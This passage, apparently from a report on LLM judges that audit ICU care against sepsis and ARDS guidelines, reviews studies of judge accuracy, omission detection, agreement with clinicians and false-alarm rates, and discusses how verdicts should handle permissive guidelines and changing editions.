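| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99 | 100 | 30 |
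| Order contradicts a laboratory result | 60 | 78 | 85 | 100 |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| Misreported value | 60 | 49 | 35 | 70 |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Wrong test, drug or referral code | 60 | 95 | 100 | 0 |
| All errors | 416 | 84 | 87 | 71 |

Misreported values were the hardest errors for the judges to catch. Voting made the result worse, because most judges missed these errors and outvoted the ones that caught them. Ghafouri also read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge had noted that a value contradicted the record. Failing to flag misreported values is a serious weakness in an ICU judge, because many guideline checks depend on a single number, such as a lactate or a plateau pressure.

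The judges flagged 95% of the records in which the agent skipped a laboratory check, but this overstates how well they told skipped checks from completed ones. Their paired discrimination for this error was no higher than 0.74, so they must also have flagged about a fifth or more of the correct twins, in which the agent had done the check.

Because the judges and the rule checker had different weaknesses, flagging a record when either the checker or a majority of judges found a problem caught 97% of the errors. For every error type except misreported values, either the checker or the majority caught all the cases, so the dozen or so missed errors must all have been misreported values.

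But the 97% figure probably overstates how well the checker performs. Ghafouri selected the correct records partly because they had passed the checker, so it couldn't raise a false alarm on any of them. Several of the checker's rules, such as those on dosing and patient identity, also closely match the planted errors. A hospital's own rules would have to catch errors that nobody had anticipated.

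MedGemma 27B, which is Gemma 3 27B with further medical training, had lower paired discrimination than the original (0.73 against 0.81). It missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other judges caught all nine. Nine cases is a very small sample, but the results suggest that medical training does not guarantee a safer judge.

The tasks were short, and each faulty record contained one planted error. Most of the errors were also slips that nobody would defend. A tenfold overdose of potassium, for example, is wrong under any guideline. The judges would probably score lower on decisions about which doctors can reasonably disagree, such as giving one litre of fluid to a patient with a weak heart.

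### Why omissions are hard to see

Doctors often harm ICU patients by leaving something out, such as an antibiotic or a delirium screen. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measures how well judges detect omissions in a related task, checking notes that AI systems write from consultation recordings.

Fox and colleagues built pairs of notes that differed by one fact. In 293 pairs, the flawed note lacked something from the consultation, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. In another 202, it contained added or altered information. The judges read the transcript and one note at a time. Fox and colleagues then measured how often the flawed note scored lower than the correct one, counting ties as half, so chance performance is 0.5.

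Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered information but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. For yes-or-no verdicts, this measure converts exactly to Ghafouri's:

Ghafouri's score = 2 × Fox's score − 1

On Ghafouri's scale, where chance is 0, the judges scored roughly 0.58 to 0.89 for added or altered information and 0 to 0.27 for omissions.

Missing facts are harder for the judge to detect than false statements, which it can compare with the transcript. To notice an omission, the judge must first work out what the note should contain. Fox and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this difficulty to attention, the mechanism language models use to relate parts of a text to each other, because a missing fact leaves no text to attend to.

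Telling the judges to look for missing information increased both detection and false alarms. Asking eight times and averaging the answers helped only slightly. Among the designs that gave a score, the best flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of perfect ones, so it was useless in practice.

Fox and colleagues had more success when they split the task in two, though the model still missed most of the notes with omissions. It first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether the note contained each one. A version that did this in several steps detected 24.6% of the flawed notes, with false alarms on 2.7% of the perfect ones. A version that used a single long prompt detected 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%.

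In the eight basic designs, the model also had to answer without extended reasoning, and the single long prompt became useful only when the model was allowed to reason. Current models that reason at length might therefore do better. But when Fox and colleagues repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model, omissions were still much harder to detect than false statements.

This matters for guideline checks because guidelines mostly list what clinicians should do. If a patient with severe ARDS spends the whole week on their back, the chart may contain no entry about turning them for a judge to mark wrong. Ghafouri's judges caught skipped laboratory checks more easily, probably because the order was still in the record and showed which check should have come before it.

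Unlike a consultation transcript, a guideline already provides a list of things to look for. But checking every patient against all 129 sepsis statements would be a mistake. Fox and colleagues tried a crude method that checked about 62 facts per consultation, and it flagged 98.7% of the perfect notes. An ICU judge also has to allow for care that staff gave but didn't write down.

Omissions are also common in what AI systems propose. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on decisions for 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer. It scored answers against criteria written for each patient and counted omissions separately from errors, which a single score for "wrong" would have merged. Omissions made up 33.4% of the decision ratings in the initial work-up and 30.4% in follow-up, while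 in staging, errors were the main problem (48.2%).

A judge may correctly report that something is missing from an answer but misidentify what it is. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study of answers to patients in which judges and clinicians rarely named the same omission when both called an answer incomplete. A validation study should therefore compare the judges' and clinicians' reasons as well as their labels.

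### Judges compared with clinicians

Studies comparing judges with clinicians have produced very mixed results. Li and colleagues found raw agreement with experts ranging from 0.66 to 0.96 across healthcare studies, with a median of 0.83, but the worst failures are hard to see in averages like these.

Gershon and colleagues (2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) evaluated judges of a paediatric decision-support system. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues' summary, the judges agreed with physicians when they rated safety on a graded scale, but when asked for a pass or a fail, they passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Both results are possible because a judge that gives unsafe answers 3 out of 5 and safe ones 5 will follow the physicians' ratings closely, yet pass every answer if it counts 3 as a pass.

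*LLMs as Medical Evaluators Show Correlation With Pediatricians*, an earlier poster from the same group (Gershon, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues), shows that agreement with doctors varied by model and criterion. Three paediatricians and four OpenAI models graded 51 answers. The average correlation with the doctors ranged from 0.25 for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.51 for o3-mini. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest correlation on any single criterion (0.77, for faithfulness) and the lowest (−0.2, for whether the answer was actionable).

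In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight judges on German clinical texts, then asked what would change if a well-performing judge replaced the expert panel.

| Task | Effect of replacing the experts |
|---|---|
| Rate one text on a scale | 57.2% of ratings changed |
| Choose the better of two discharge summaries | 41.7% of winners changed |
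| Detect errors in letters to patients | 10% of major or critical errors missed |

The first figure sounds worse than it is, because it counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 1 to 5. The direction of the changes is more worrying, because the judge tended to rate texts as more accurate and less thorough than the experts did. The 10% miss rate (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%) is for the combination of judge and prompt that found the most errors, which also raised many false alarms. The worst combination, MedGemma with detailed rules, found only 13% of the errors.

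Pakull and colleagues also found that detailed written rules made every model's ratings on a scale less accurate. The same kind of prompt helped four models detect errors but made MedGemma worse at it. These findings are relevant to guideline-based judging because a guideline in the prompt is also a set of detailed rules. Worked examples often helped more with ratings, but no type of prompt improved all three tasks for any model.

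They report that judges differed most from the experts on texts where the experts were unanimous. But their measure is stricter in those cases, and the average rating error was slightly lower there. Their recommendation to report results separately for agreed and disputed cases is still good.

Judges do better on some narrow tasks. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians (kappa 0.852) on answers to questions from surgical patients. The judge and the physicians used the same four categories. CPGBench's judge had a similarly simple task and reached a kappa of 0.70. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of models scored within one point of clinicians 79–93% of the time, while clinicians scored within one point of each other 63–93% of the time. The panel and the clinicians agreed least on safety.

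Stronger commercial models can also fail to match clinicians' ratings. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Williams and colleagues in which even the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. That study appears to be *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, whose judges included GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4.1-Opus. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

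Using several judges helps little when they make the same mistakes. Combining all six of Ghafouri's judges raised paired discrimination only to about 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single judge. Williams and colleagues found similarly small gains, and Gershon's panels were no closer to the physicians than the best single judge. Gershon's judges also agreed with one another more than with the physicians, so agreement among models is poor evidence that they are right.

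It is also hard to predict whether a judge will be too lenient or too strict. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician on 50 answers. The panel in *PatientAgentBench* tended to be stricter than clinicians, as did the GPT-5 models on Gershon's poster. The wording of the prompt can matter even more. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

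### How many warnings would be correct?

When harmful actions are rare, many of the alarms raised by even an accurate judge are false. Gemma 3 27B, one of Ghafouri's two best judges, had a sensitivity of 85% and raised false alarms on 3% of correct records. Suppose it reviewed 10,000 ICU actions at the same rates, and 5.19% of them were harmful, the share that the RealICU physicians found. It would flag about 441 of the 519 harmful actions and about 284 of the others, so about 39% of its alarms would be false.

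- Harmful actions: 10,000 × 0.0519 = 519
- Harmful actions caught: 519 × 0.85 = 441
- False alarms: 9,481 × 0.03 = 284
- Correct warnings: 441 / (441 + 284) = 61%

The judge would miss 78 harmful actions, and about four in ten of its warnings would be wrong. Two of Ghafouri's other judges show how much the balance can vary:

| Judge | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Harmful actions caught (of 519) | False alarms | Warnings that are correct |
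|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | 368 | 95 | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | 441 | 284 | 61% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 498 | 1,327 | 27% |

The judge that catches the most harmful actions, gpt-oss 120B, also raises many false alarms. Using it instead of Gemma would catch 57 more harmful actions but raise 1,043 more false alarms. That might be acceptable if a second check filtered the warnings, but probably not if each one interrupted a nurse.

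A unit with 20 patients would generate about 1,300 actions a day at RealICU's rate of one new action per patient every 22 minutes. Gemma would raise about 95 warnings a day, 37 of them false. Staff would need time to check them all, and might start to ignore them.

Real results could easily be worse. Harmful actions may be rarer in an ordinary ICU than in RealICU, which includes many deaths. Ghafouri calculates that if only 1% of records contained an error, 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct. Real harmful actions are also less obvious than planted ones. If Gemma's sensitivity fell to 50% and its false alarm rate stayed at 3%, it would catch about 260 of the 519 harmful actions and fewer than half of its warnings would be correct.

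### What nobody has measured well

A hospital that wants to check its sepsis care needs to know how often a judge is right about each recommendation, such as the timing of antibiotics or the choice of vasopressor. Few studies report this for real ICU records. Ghafouri used a simulated system, Fox and colleagues studied consultation notes, and Pakull and colleagues studied clinical documents. RealICU uses real ICU records, but Oracle's F1 of 0.895 combines every kind of action.

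The German system that applied six computable recommendations comes closest, but its 97% accuracy is for software that runs fixed rules. That is weak evidence of how accurate a language model would be when it has to interpret a guideline.

Measuring a judge's accuracy on each recommendation separately would take a lot of expert time. To estimate a judge's sensitivity of about 85% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need roughly 49 harmful departures from a single recommendation. If 5.19% of the relevant actions were harmful, clinicians would have to review about 940 actions to find that many. RealICU's physicians found only about 114 harmful actions across all kinds of treatment.

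Researchers could reduce the work by planting errors in real ICU records, for example by delaying an antibiotic or removing a delirium screen. They would still need a random sample of unaltered records to measure false alarms and to find mistakes that nobody thought to plant. Many judges don't get even basic validation. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used judges. In 13 of those studies, no human experts validated the judge, and the rest used a median of three experts.

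## What should a judge say when the guideline is permissive or silent?

Many cases under the 2026 sepsis guideline have no right verdict, because the panel accepts more than one treatment, gives no advice, or leaves the details to the clinician. Testing a judge's accuracy assumes that every case has one. If the judge can only answer "right" or "wrong" in these cases, it has to apply a rule that isn't in the guideline.

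### Where the sepsis guideline leaves a verdict open

The quoted wording below comes from SCCM's list of the 2026 statements.

| Type | Example | What a judge can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Case by case | In unstable shock, a vasopressor alongside the first fluid "may be warranted on a case-by-case basis" | Whether the patient had signs of unstable shock, such as mottled skin |
| Either option | "either continuous or intermittent renal replacement therapy" (dialysis) | Whether the patient needed dialysis at all |
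| Insufficient evidence | No recommendation on midodrine, a tablet that raises blood pressure | Whether the patient also got the treatments the panel does suggest |
| No threshold | "frequent, ongoing reassessment" during the first fluid | Whether anyone reassessed the patient |
| Outside the evidence | Advice against beta-blockers (drugs that slow the heart), drawn from trials of short-acting intravenous ones as a treatment for shock | Why the patient was on a beta-blocker |

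Seven recommendations accept either of two options. Prescott and colleagues worded them this way when they judged the options equal overall, after weighing cost and fairness as well as benefit and harm. For fluid after the first 30 mL/kg, four trials with 3,320 patients found no difference in deaths between restrictive and liberal strategies (relative risk 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.10). For oxygen, ten trials with 24,022 patients found a relative risk of 1.02 (0.99 to 1.05) with lower targets. A judge therefore has fairly good grounds for accepting either option.

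A clinician's choice still has limits when the guideline is permissive or silent. A saturation of 85% is below both oxygen ranges the trials tested. For septic shock with a weak heart, the panel accepts norepinephrine or epinephrine, but a judge should also consider the panel's comment that norepinephrine may be better for a patient with a fast heart rhythm and epinephrine for one with a slow rhythm.

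"Insufficient evidence" means that the panel looked at the evidence and couldn't reach a conclusion. It found four small trials of midodrine, with 180 septic shock patients in total, and its finding of insufficient evidence isn't advice against the drug. The panel also found insufficient evidence on therapies for memory and thinking after sepsis, but considers it reasonable for services that already offer them to continue.

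The difference between the two types is partly a matter of house style. On the choice between liberal and restrictive fluid, the European society (ESICM) wrote that it "cannot recommend for or against" either strategy. Prescott and colleagues regard their own position as much the same, but explain that their rules led them to write "either". A judge that classifies by phrase would return "no guidance" under the ESICM guideline and "either is fine" under theirs for the same treatment decision.

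The sepsis guideline is also inconsistent about methylene blue. The formal statement reports insufficient evidence, but the explanation below it says the panel "made a conditional recommendation for either using or not using" the drug. A judge that searches the guideline could retrieve either passage. The formal statement should take precedence, because the panel's voting rules covered statements and their remarks.

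The panel never looked for evidence on some questions. It didn't prioritize the question of whether to add angiotensin II, another vasopressor, as a second or third drug. It also left ultrasound out of its review of heart monitoring, although a separate SCCM guideline covers ultrasound. In these cases, a judge should report that this guideline gives no advice, which is a narrower claim than saying that the answer is unknown.

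The hardest gap to spot is a recommendation whose wording is broader than its evidence. The panel suggests high-flow nasal oxygen before mask ventilation for adults with sepsis and low blood oxygen. The supporting trials excluded patients with fluid in the lungs from heart failure or a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The wording still covers a patient with sepsis and a COPD flare-up, so a judge that reads only the recommendation would fault the clinician for choosing mask ventilation.

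### Can the panel's own habits serve as a standard?

When evidence was weak or missing, the panel sometimes surveyed its own members and published the results as "in our practice" notes. For methylene blue as a rescue therapy, 69% of members never or almost never use it, 23% sometimes do, 6% usually do, and 1.5% (one person on a panel of 69) almost always do.

The panel's warning that these notes aren't guidance applies to methylene blue, so a judge shouldn't go beyond "insufficient evidence" and conclude from the survey that the drug goes against expert practice. The survey reports how often panelists use the drug, not whether they would have given it to a particular patient. A specialist who uses it once a year, when everything else has failed, could truthfully answer "almost never" and still have given it in the case under review.

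Practice also depends on what equipment a hospital has. Three quarters of panelists have cardiac output monitors that use an arterial catheter, but only 31% have fully noninvasive ones. Other questions have no majority answer to follow. Panelists who give steroids for septic shock disagree about when to start: 34% do so at a norepinephrine dose below 0.2 micrograms per kg per minute, 38% between 0.2 and 0.3, and 28% above that.

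A practice shared by a clear majority of panelists can still be a poor standard for judging care. The panel accepts blood pressure monitoring by cuff or by arterial catheter, though it advises a catheter for sicker patients, and 62.7% of panelists generally use a catheter in septic shock. The EVERDAC trial then randomised 1,010 patients with failing circulation to early catheters or to cuffs, with patients in the cuff group receiving a catheter only if they met set safety criteria. By day 28, 36.9% of the catheter group and 34.3% of the cuff group had died, which met the trial's test for showing that cuffs were no worse. A judge that used the majority practice as its standard would have marked down the care of the entire cuff group.

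Hallie Prescott, who co-led the panel, explains in the University of Michigan's *Surviving sepsis* that guideline panels now rely less on members comparing their own practice and more on structured evidence reviews. Using the survey as a standard would partly reverse that change.

The figures have a modest use. About 30% of panelists use methylene blue at least sometimes, so a judge would be wrong to say that no expert uses it. The figures for midodrine are more informative. A third of panelists use it, but nearly all of them wait until the worst of the shock has passed, and only about 3% of the whole panel give it early to avoid a vasopressor drip. Early use is rare enough that a judge has good reason to ask a clinician why they chose it, but not to call it an error.

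### Is it an error to depart from a conditional recommendation?

Most departures a judge finds will be from conditional recommendations, because these far outnumber strong ones. GRADE discourages their use as quality measures but doesn't forbid it. Prescott and colleagues write that conditional recommendations are "less likely to be suitable for rigid performance metrics or enforcement". The ATS accepts adherence to strong recommendations as a quality measure, but tells clinicians that when a recommendation is conditional, different choices will suit different patients.

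The argument against treating a departure from a conditional recommendation as an error is that a substantial minority of well-informed patients would decline the recommended treatment. Suppose 80 of 100 fully informed patients would accept a treatment and 20 would refuse. A unit that gave every patient what they wanted would follow the recommendation 80% of the time, and a judge that flagged every departure would raise 20 false alarms. The same judge would flag nothing in a unit that treated all 100, although that unit would have treated 20 patients against their wishes.

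This argument is sound for decisions that patients or families make. For example, the panel suggested removing excess fluid after the worst of septic shock. The evidence on survival was very uncertain, and the patient representatives' strong wish to avoid swelling influenced the advice. A patient who minded swelling less could reasonably choose differently.

Patient preferences matter less in the first hour of shock, when clinicians don't ask patients whether they would prefer 20 or 30 mL/kg of fluid. *A guide for health professionals to interpret and use recommendations in guidelines* (2016) lists four main factors behind a GRADE recommendation: the balance of benefit and harm, the certainty of the evidence, patients' values, and resources. The fluid recommendation has low-certainty evidence, and its remarks concern the patient's condition more than their preferences. Giving less fluid than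 recommended could therefore be a real mistake, but the judge can't establish that from the recommendation, because the panel isn't confident that giving less does harm.

A conditional recommendation is still advice to do something for most patients. If a chart shows 12 mL/kg of fluid and no reason for stopping there, the clinician may have had a good reason or may have forgotten, and a reviewer should find out which. A pattern is more telling than a single case, because individual circumstances are unlikely to explain why a unit departs from the same suggestion in nine patients out of ten.

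An unexplained departure deserves review, and the judge should phrase it as a question, such as "Why was 30 mL/kg not reached, given that the notes include no reason?" But a written reason doesn't prove the decision was good, just as it doesn't under SEP-1's fluid exception.

The label "strong" isn't fully reliable either. *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations*, an interview study of World Health Organization panels, examined strong recommendations that GRADE's norms didn't support. The reasons for them included politics and doubts about whether conditional recommendations were worth making. The study covers guidelines approved between 2007 and 2012, and nothing suggests that the sepsis panel reasoned this way. Still, it gives a judge good reason to report certainty alongside strength, particularly for advice such as the one-hour antibiotic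 target, a strong recommendation based on very low-certainty evidence.

### Do models recognise when they can't decide?

A judge also has to detect when the patient's record contains too little information for a verdict. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 clinical scoring systems. One, CHADS2, estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for a previous stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and age 75 or over. A total of two or more means high risk.

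Missing information doesn't always prevent an answer. If a patient has had a stroke, the total is at least two, whether or not they have diabetes. If the only known fact is high blood pressure, the total could fall on either side of the threshold. With S_min and S_max as the lowest and highest totals still possible, and T as the threshold:

- the patient meets the criterion if S_min ≥ T
- the patient doesn't meet it if S_max < T
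- nobody can tell if S_min < T ≤ S_max.

Watanabe and colleagues wrote 94 cases, some complete and some with facts removed, and gave them to eight models. They tested each model only on scoring systems it had explained correctly, so not knowing the rules can't explain the errors. The models could answer "met", "not met" or "unable to determine". One prompt asked only for a judgment. A cautious prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, warned that mistakes would have terrible consequences and told the model to choose "unable to determine" if unsure.

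With complete information, the models were right at least 93% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of them when facts were missing.

| Model | Answer still possible, plain prompt | Answer still possible, cautious prompt | No answer possible, plain prompt | No answer possible, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 85 | 11 | 57 |
| o3-pro | 97 | 97 | 34 | 47 |
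| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 100 | 43 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 93 | 57 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 | 62 | 64 | 86 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 gave an answer in 89% of cases where a missing fact made the answer impossible to know. Watanabe and colleagues examined 125 errors made with a step-by-step prompt and found that in 102, the model had filled in a plausible value for the missing fact, often by treating anything unmentioned as absent. Asking the models to check their own answers didn't help.

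In Watanabe and colleagues' study, the cautious prompt improved all eight models on the undecidable cases, and only Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the decidable ones. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that reducing premature answers inevitably makes models refuse more cases that they could decide. Each model saw at most about 30 cases of each kind, so small differences mean little, but the prompt looks well worth using.

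The test may be harsh on a reader who takes silence about a stroke to mean "no stroke", because doctors often leave out normal findings. Making the same assumption about measurements is dangerous, though, since a missing blood gas result may mean that nobody did the test. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may be better at this.

The same test works for guideline checks. The 70 kg patient with septic shock needs 2.1 litres to reach 30 mL/kg. Suppose the hospital gave 1.6 litres, and the ambulance crew could have given up to a litre more, but their record is missing. The total is then between 1.6 and 2.6 litres, so the judge can't tell whether the patient received 30 mL/kg. If the hospital gave 2.2 litres, the missing record doesn't affect the answer.

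In ClinDet-Bench, the rules are clear but facts are missing. Cheng and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which the guidance itself is uncertain. They asked ChatGPT-5, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 nine questions drawn from guidelines about fluid in sepsis, in English and Chinese, on three consecutive days. Three intensive-care specialists rated the answers without knowing which model had written them.

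ChatGPT-5 had the highest accuracy in English, though the differences between models weren't statistically significant. All three models were highly consistent from day to day. But Cheng and colleagues report consistently overconfident answers on points the guideline marks as uncertain. The specialists scored accuracy, completeness and consistency, not overconfidence, so this is more an observation than a measured rate. Still, it suggests that asking a judge the same question several times is a poor way to detect overconfidence, since a model can give the same overconfident answer every time.

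### Five verdicts

A judge needs separate labels for these situations. RealICU's "acceptable" could cover several of them.

| Verdict | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Required | A strong recommendation or good practice statement calls for the action, and no exception fits | Antibiotics in septic shock |
| Advised against | A strong recommendation opposes the action | Starches for resuscitation |
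| Either acceptable | The panel accepts both options, or only suggests one of them | Liberal or restrictive fluid after 30 mL/kg |
| No guidance | The panel found too little evidence, never took up the question, or relied on trials that excluded such patients | Methylene blue |
| Record insufficient | A missing fact could change the verdict | An antibiotic dose with no recorded time |

Conditional recommendations belong under "either acceptable", with the panel's preference noted beside the verdict. This applies even when the panel suggests against a treatment, as it does for intravenous vitamin C. Many conditional recommendations have the form "X over Y", which is both a suggestion for X and a suggestion against Y, so treating suggestions for and against differently would make the verdict depend on the panel's phrasing. When a clinician departs from the preference without giving a reason,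 the judge can add a request for review.

PADIS makes no recommendation about antipsychotics for delirium, so "no guidance" would be the right verdict on their use. That verdict doesn't mean a treatment is safe. The concentrated salt that ICU-Evo proposed for the woman with high sodium was dangerous, yet it would get the same verdict under all three guidelines. The judge therefore needs a separate place to report likely harm and the evidence for it.

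Before giving a verdict, the judge should list the facts the verdict depends on. If one is missing, it should try the possible values, including unlikely ones, and answer "record insufficient" only if those values lead to different verdicts. It should also name the missing fact so someone can look for it.

### Three cases

A 60-year-old with septic shock has had 30 mL/kg of fluid, and the lactate is still 4 mmol/L. The clinician raises the norepinephrine dose and gives no more fluid. The verdict is "either acceptable", as it would have been if the clinician had given another litre. If the patient also had heart failure and received two more litres with no examination in the notes, the verdict on the strategy would stay the same. But the judge should ask for a review, because the panel names heart failure as a factor in this choice and nobody appears to have considered it.

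In the second case, a patient's norepinephrine dose has doubled in four hours, and the clinician adds midodrine tablets but no vasopressin. These two decisions need separate verdicts. The verdict on giving midodrine is "no guidance". The verdict on leaving out vasopressin is "either acceptable", with a note that the panel prefers to add it when the norepinephrine dose is rising. If the patient's notes give no reason for leaving it out, the judge should request one. A single verdict of "wrong drug" would wrongly imply that the panel had advised against midodrine.

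The third patient has sepsis and has reached day three without a drug to prevent blood clots. The panel strongly recommends one unless there is a contraindication, such as serious bleeding. The judge has the medication record and blood results but no clinical notes or scan reports. Withholding the drug was right if the patient has been bleeding and probably an error otherwise, so the verdict is "record insufficient", and the missing item is any note about bleeding. Assuming there was no bleeding because nobody mentioned it would be the most common mistake in ClinDet-Bench. If a scan report then showed a fresh bleed in the brain, the judge could accept the omission without the notes.

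## Which guideline and which edition should apply?

These verdicts depend on the text the judge applies, and panels rewrite that text every few years. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign published editions in 2004, 2008, 2012, 2016, 2021 and 2026. Other societies issue guidelines on some of the same treatments, and the guidelines don't always agree.

### Three sepsis recommendations since 2016

| | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 |
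|---|---|---|---|
| First fluid in septic shock | "We recommend" at least 30 mL/kg in 3 hours (strong) | "We suggest" the same volume (weak) | "We suggest" the same volume, with three remarks (conditional) |
| MAP target at age 65 or over | 65 mm Hg, as for younger adults (strong) | 65 mm Hg, as for younger adults (strong) | 60–65 mm Hg (conditional) |
| Corticosteroids in septic shock | Suggested only if fluid and vasopressors fail to restore stability (weak) | Suggested if the patient still needs a vasopressor (weak) | Suggested (conditional) |

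The 2021 panel downgraded the fluid advice from strong to weak because the evidence was of low quality. The evidence had been of low quality in 2016 too, and the 2021 edition reports no new data that called for a change. Downgrading the advice brought it closer to GRADE's norms. If a patient received 15 mL/kg and the notes give no reason, the care departed from a strong recommendation in 2018 but only from a weak one in 2022.

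The meaning of "30 mL/kg" has also changed. The 2021 panel describes the 2016 volume as based on ideal body weight, though the 2016 recommendation doesn't specify a weight. Prescott and colleagues use actual weight unless body mass index is above 30. A man who is 170 cm tall and weighs 80 kg has an ideal weight of about 66 kg, so two litres is just enough by ideal weight but 400 mL short by actual weight. In the 2021 wording, the three hours also ran from the start of resuscitation, but the 2026 recommendation omits those words.

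The Surviving Sepsis guidelines did not adopt a lower blood pressure target for older patients until the edition after 2021. In 2016 the panel cited a pilot trial of 118 patients that suggested fewer deaths among those over 75 with a target of 60–65 mm Hg. By 2021 it had the 65 trial, which it took to show no harm from the lower target, but it kept 65 mm Hg for everyone. A 72-year-old whose MAP stays at 62 mm Hg is therefore below the target in the 2016 and 2021 editions but within the range in the next one. Calling this a failure under the older editions would be harsh, because those panels had compared 65 mm Hg with higher targets, not lower ones.

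The biggest change in direction was in the advice on corticosteroids. Three large trials were published after 2016, and in its updated analysis the panel found that steroids ended shock about a day and a half sooner. Steroids also increased muscle weakness and had no clear effect on deaths.

Overall, strong recommendations fell from 45% of the graded recommendations in 2016 to 22% in 2021 and 18% in 2026. A judge that treats departures from strong recommendations more severely would therefore tend to be harsher when using the 2016 text.

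Summaries of guideline changes can mislead a developer who uses them to update a judge. Guideline Central labels the 2026 steroid advice "downgraded" because the panel's certainty fell from moderate to low, but the advice is as strong as before and now covers more patients. The advice to use dynamic tests to guide fluid is labelled "upgraded" because its certainty rose from very low to low. Some other labels do reflect a change in strength, as with the preference for norepinephrine over vasopressin, which went from "recommend" to "suggest".

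A search program could also retrieve a review that doesn't clearly distinguish the editions. *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis* describes the 2026 panel as unable to recommend either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy after the first 30 mL/kg. That is close to the 2021 position that the evidence was insufficient, but the 2026 panel accepts either strategy. A judge should therefore take the wording from the guideline itself.

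### A case that passes and then fails

A 58-year-old with septic shock has received fluid, and norepinephrine now keeps the MAP at 67. The clinician starts hydrocortisone, a corticosteroid, at 200 mg a day. This goes against the 2016 suggestion, because fluid and a vasopressor had already restored stability. It follows the 2021 suggestion, because the patient still needs norepinephrine. Withholding the steroid would have followed the 2016 suggestion and gone against the 2021 one. Both suggestions are weak, so a judge shouldn't call either choice an error under either edition.

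The ARDS guidelines contain a more serious reversal. In 2017 ATS, ESICM and SCCM jointly suggested recruitment manoeuvres, which use high pressure to reopen collapsed lung, for moderate to severe ARDS. Qadir and colleagues later found that adding prolonged manoeuvres to higher PEEP probably increased deaths (relative risk 1.37, 95% credible interval 1.04 to 1.81). ATS now strongly recommends against prolonged manoeuvres.

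Suppose a clinician raised a patient's PEEP in steps to 40 cm H2O and held it there for two minutes. In early 2018, this would have been consistent with a conditional recommendation. Today it would go against a strong one, so the right verdict would be "advised against".

The guideline was updated well after the evidence changed. Sarina Sahetya, the update's corresponding author, says in I.M. Matters' *Get with the latest ARDS guideline* (2024) that a randomised trial showing the manoeuvre's danger came out after the 2017 guideline. The update did not appear until November 2023. A clinician who used the manoeuvre in 2022 could cite the 2017 guideline, but a reviewer could reasonably ask whether they knew about the trial.

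### Three panels on muscle relaxants

Guidelines that are current at the same time can also conflict. For example, three panels have given different advice about muscle relaxants, which paralyse patients with ARDS so that they can't breathe against the ventilator.

| Panel | Situation | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| ESICM, 2023 | Routine use in moderate to severe ARDS | Strong recommendation against |
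| ATS, 2024 | Early, severe ARDS | Conditional recommendation for |
| Surviving Sepsis, 2026 | Sepsis with moderate to severe ARDS | Intermittent doses suggested over continuous infusion |

ATS defines "early" as within 48 hours of onset and "severe" as a PaO2/FiO2 ratio of 100 or less. Qadir and colleagues pooled seven trials with 1,598 patients and found fewer deaths with muscle relaxants (relative risk 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.98). Sahetya told I.M. Matters that the European panel included five trials and got almost the same estimate, but its confidence interval was wider and the result was not statistically significant.

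The ATS result was only just statistically significant. An interval about 8% wider, on the logarithmic scale used for such ratios, would have included 1, the value for no effect. The choice of trials could therefore change whether the result was significant without changing the estimate much.

The treatment given to the comparison group probably matters more. In three trials with 431 patients, muscle relaxants reduced deaths compared with deep sedation alone (relative risk 0.72, 0.58 to 0.91). The largest trial, ROSE, compared muscle relaxants with light sedation and found no benefit (0.99, 0.86 to 1.15). Since PADIS suggests light sedation for most ventilated adults, ROSE is the better guide to whether a lightly sedated patient should receive muscle relaxants. Its result supports the European advice against using them routinely.

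The ATS advice is easier to defend for patients who already need deep sedation. Qadir and colleagues considered limiting it to deeply sedated patients who were still fighting the ventilator, but couldn't agree on clear thresholds. They instead describe reserving the drugs for patients who are deeply sedated, or who are lightly sedated but getting worse because they are fighting the ventilator despite other adjustments.

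Sahetya thinks the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the ATS also opposes giving the drugs to everyone with moderate to severe ARDS. This is a fair reading of the word "routine", though Sahetya sat on one of the two panels. If the European panel's estimate also favoured treatment, a strong recommendation against the drugs would be hard to justify by mortality alone, unless it opposed only their routine use.

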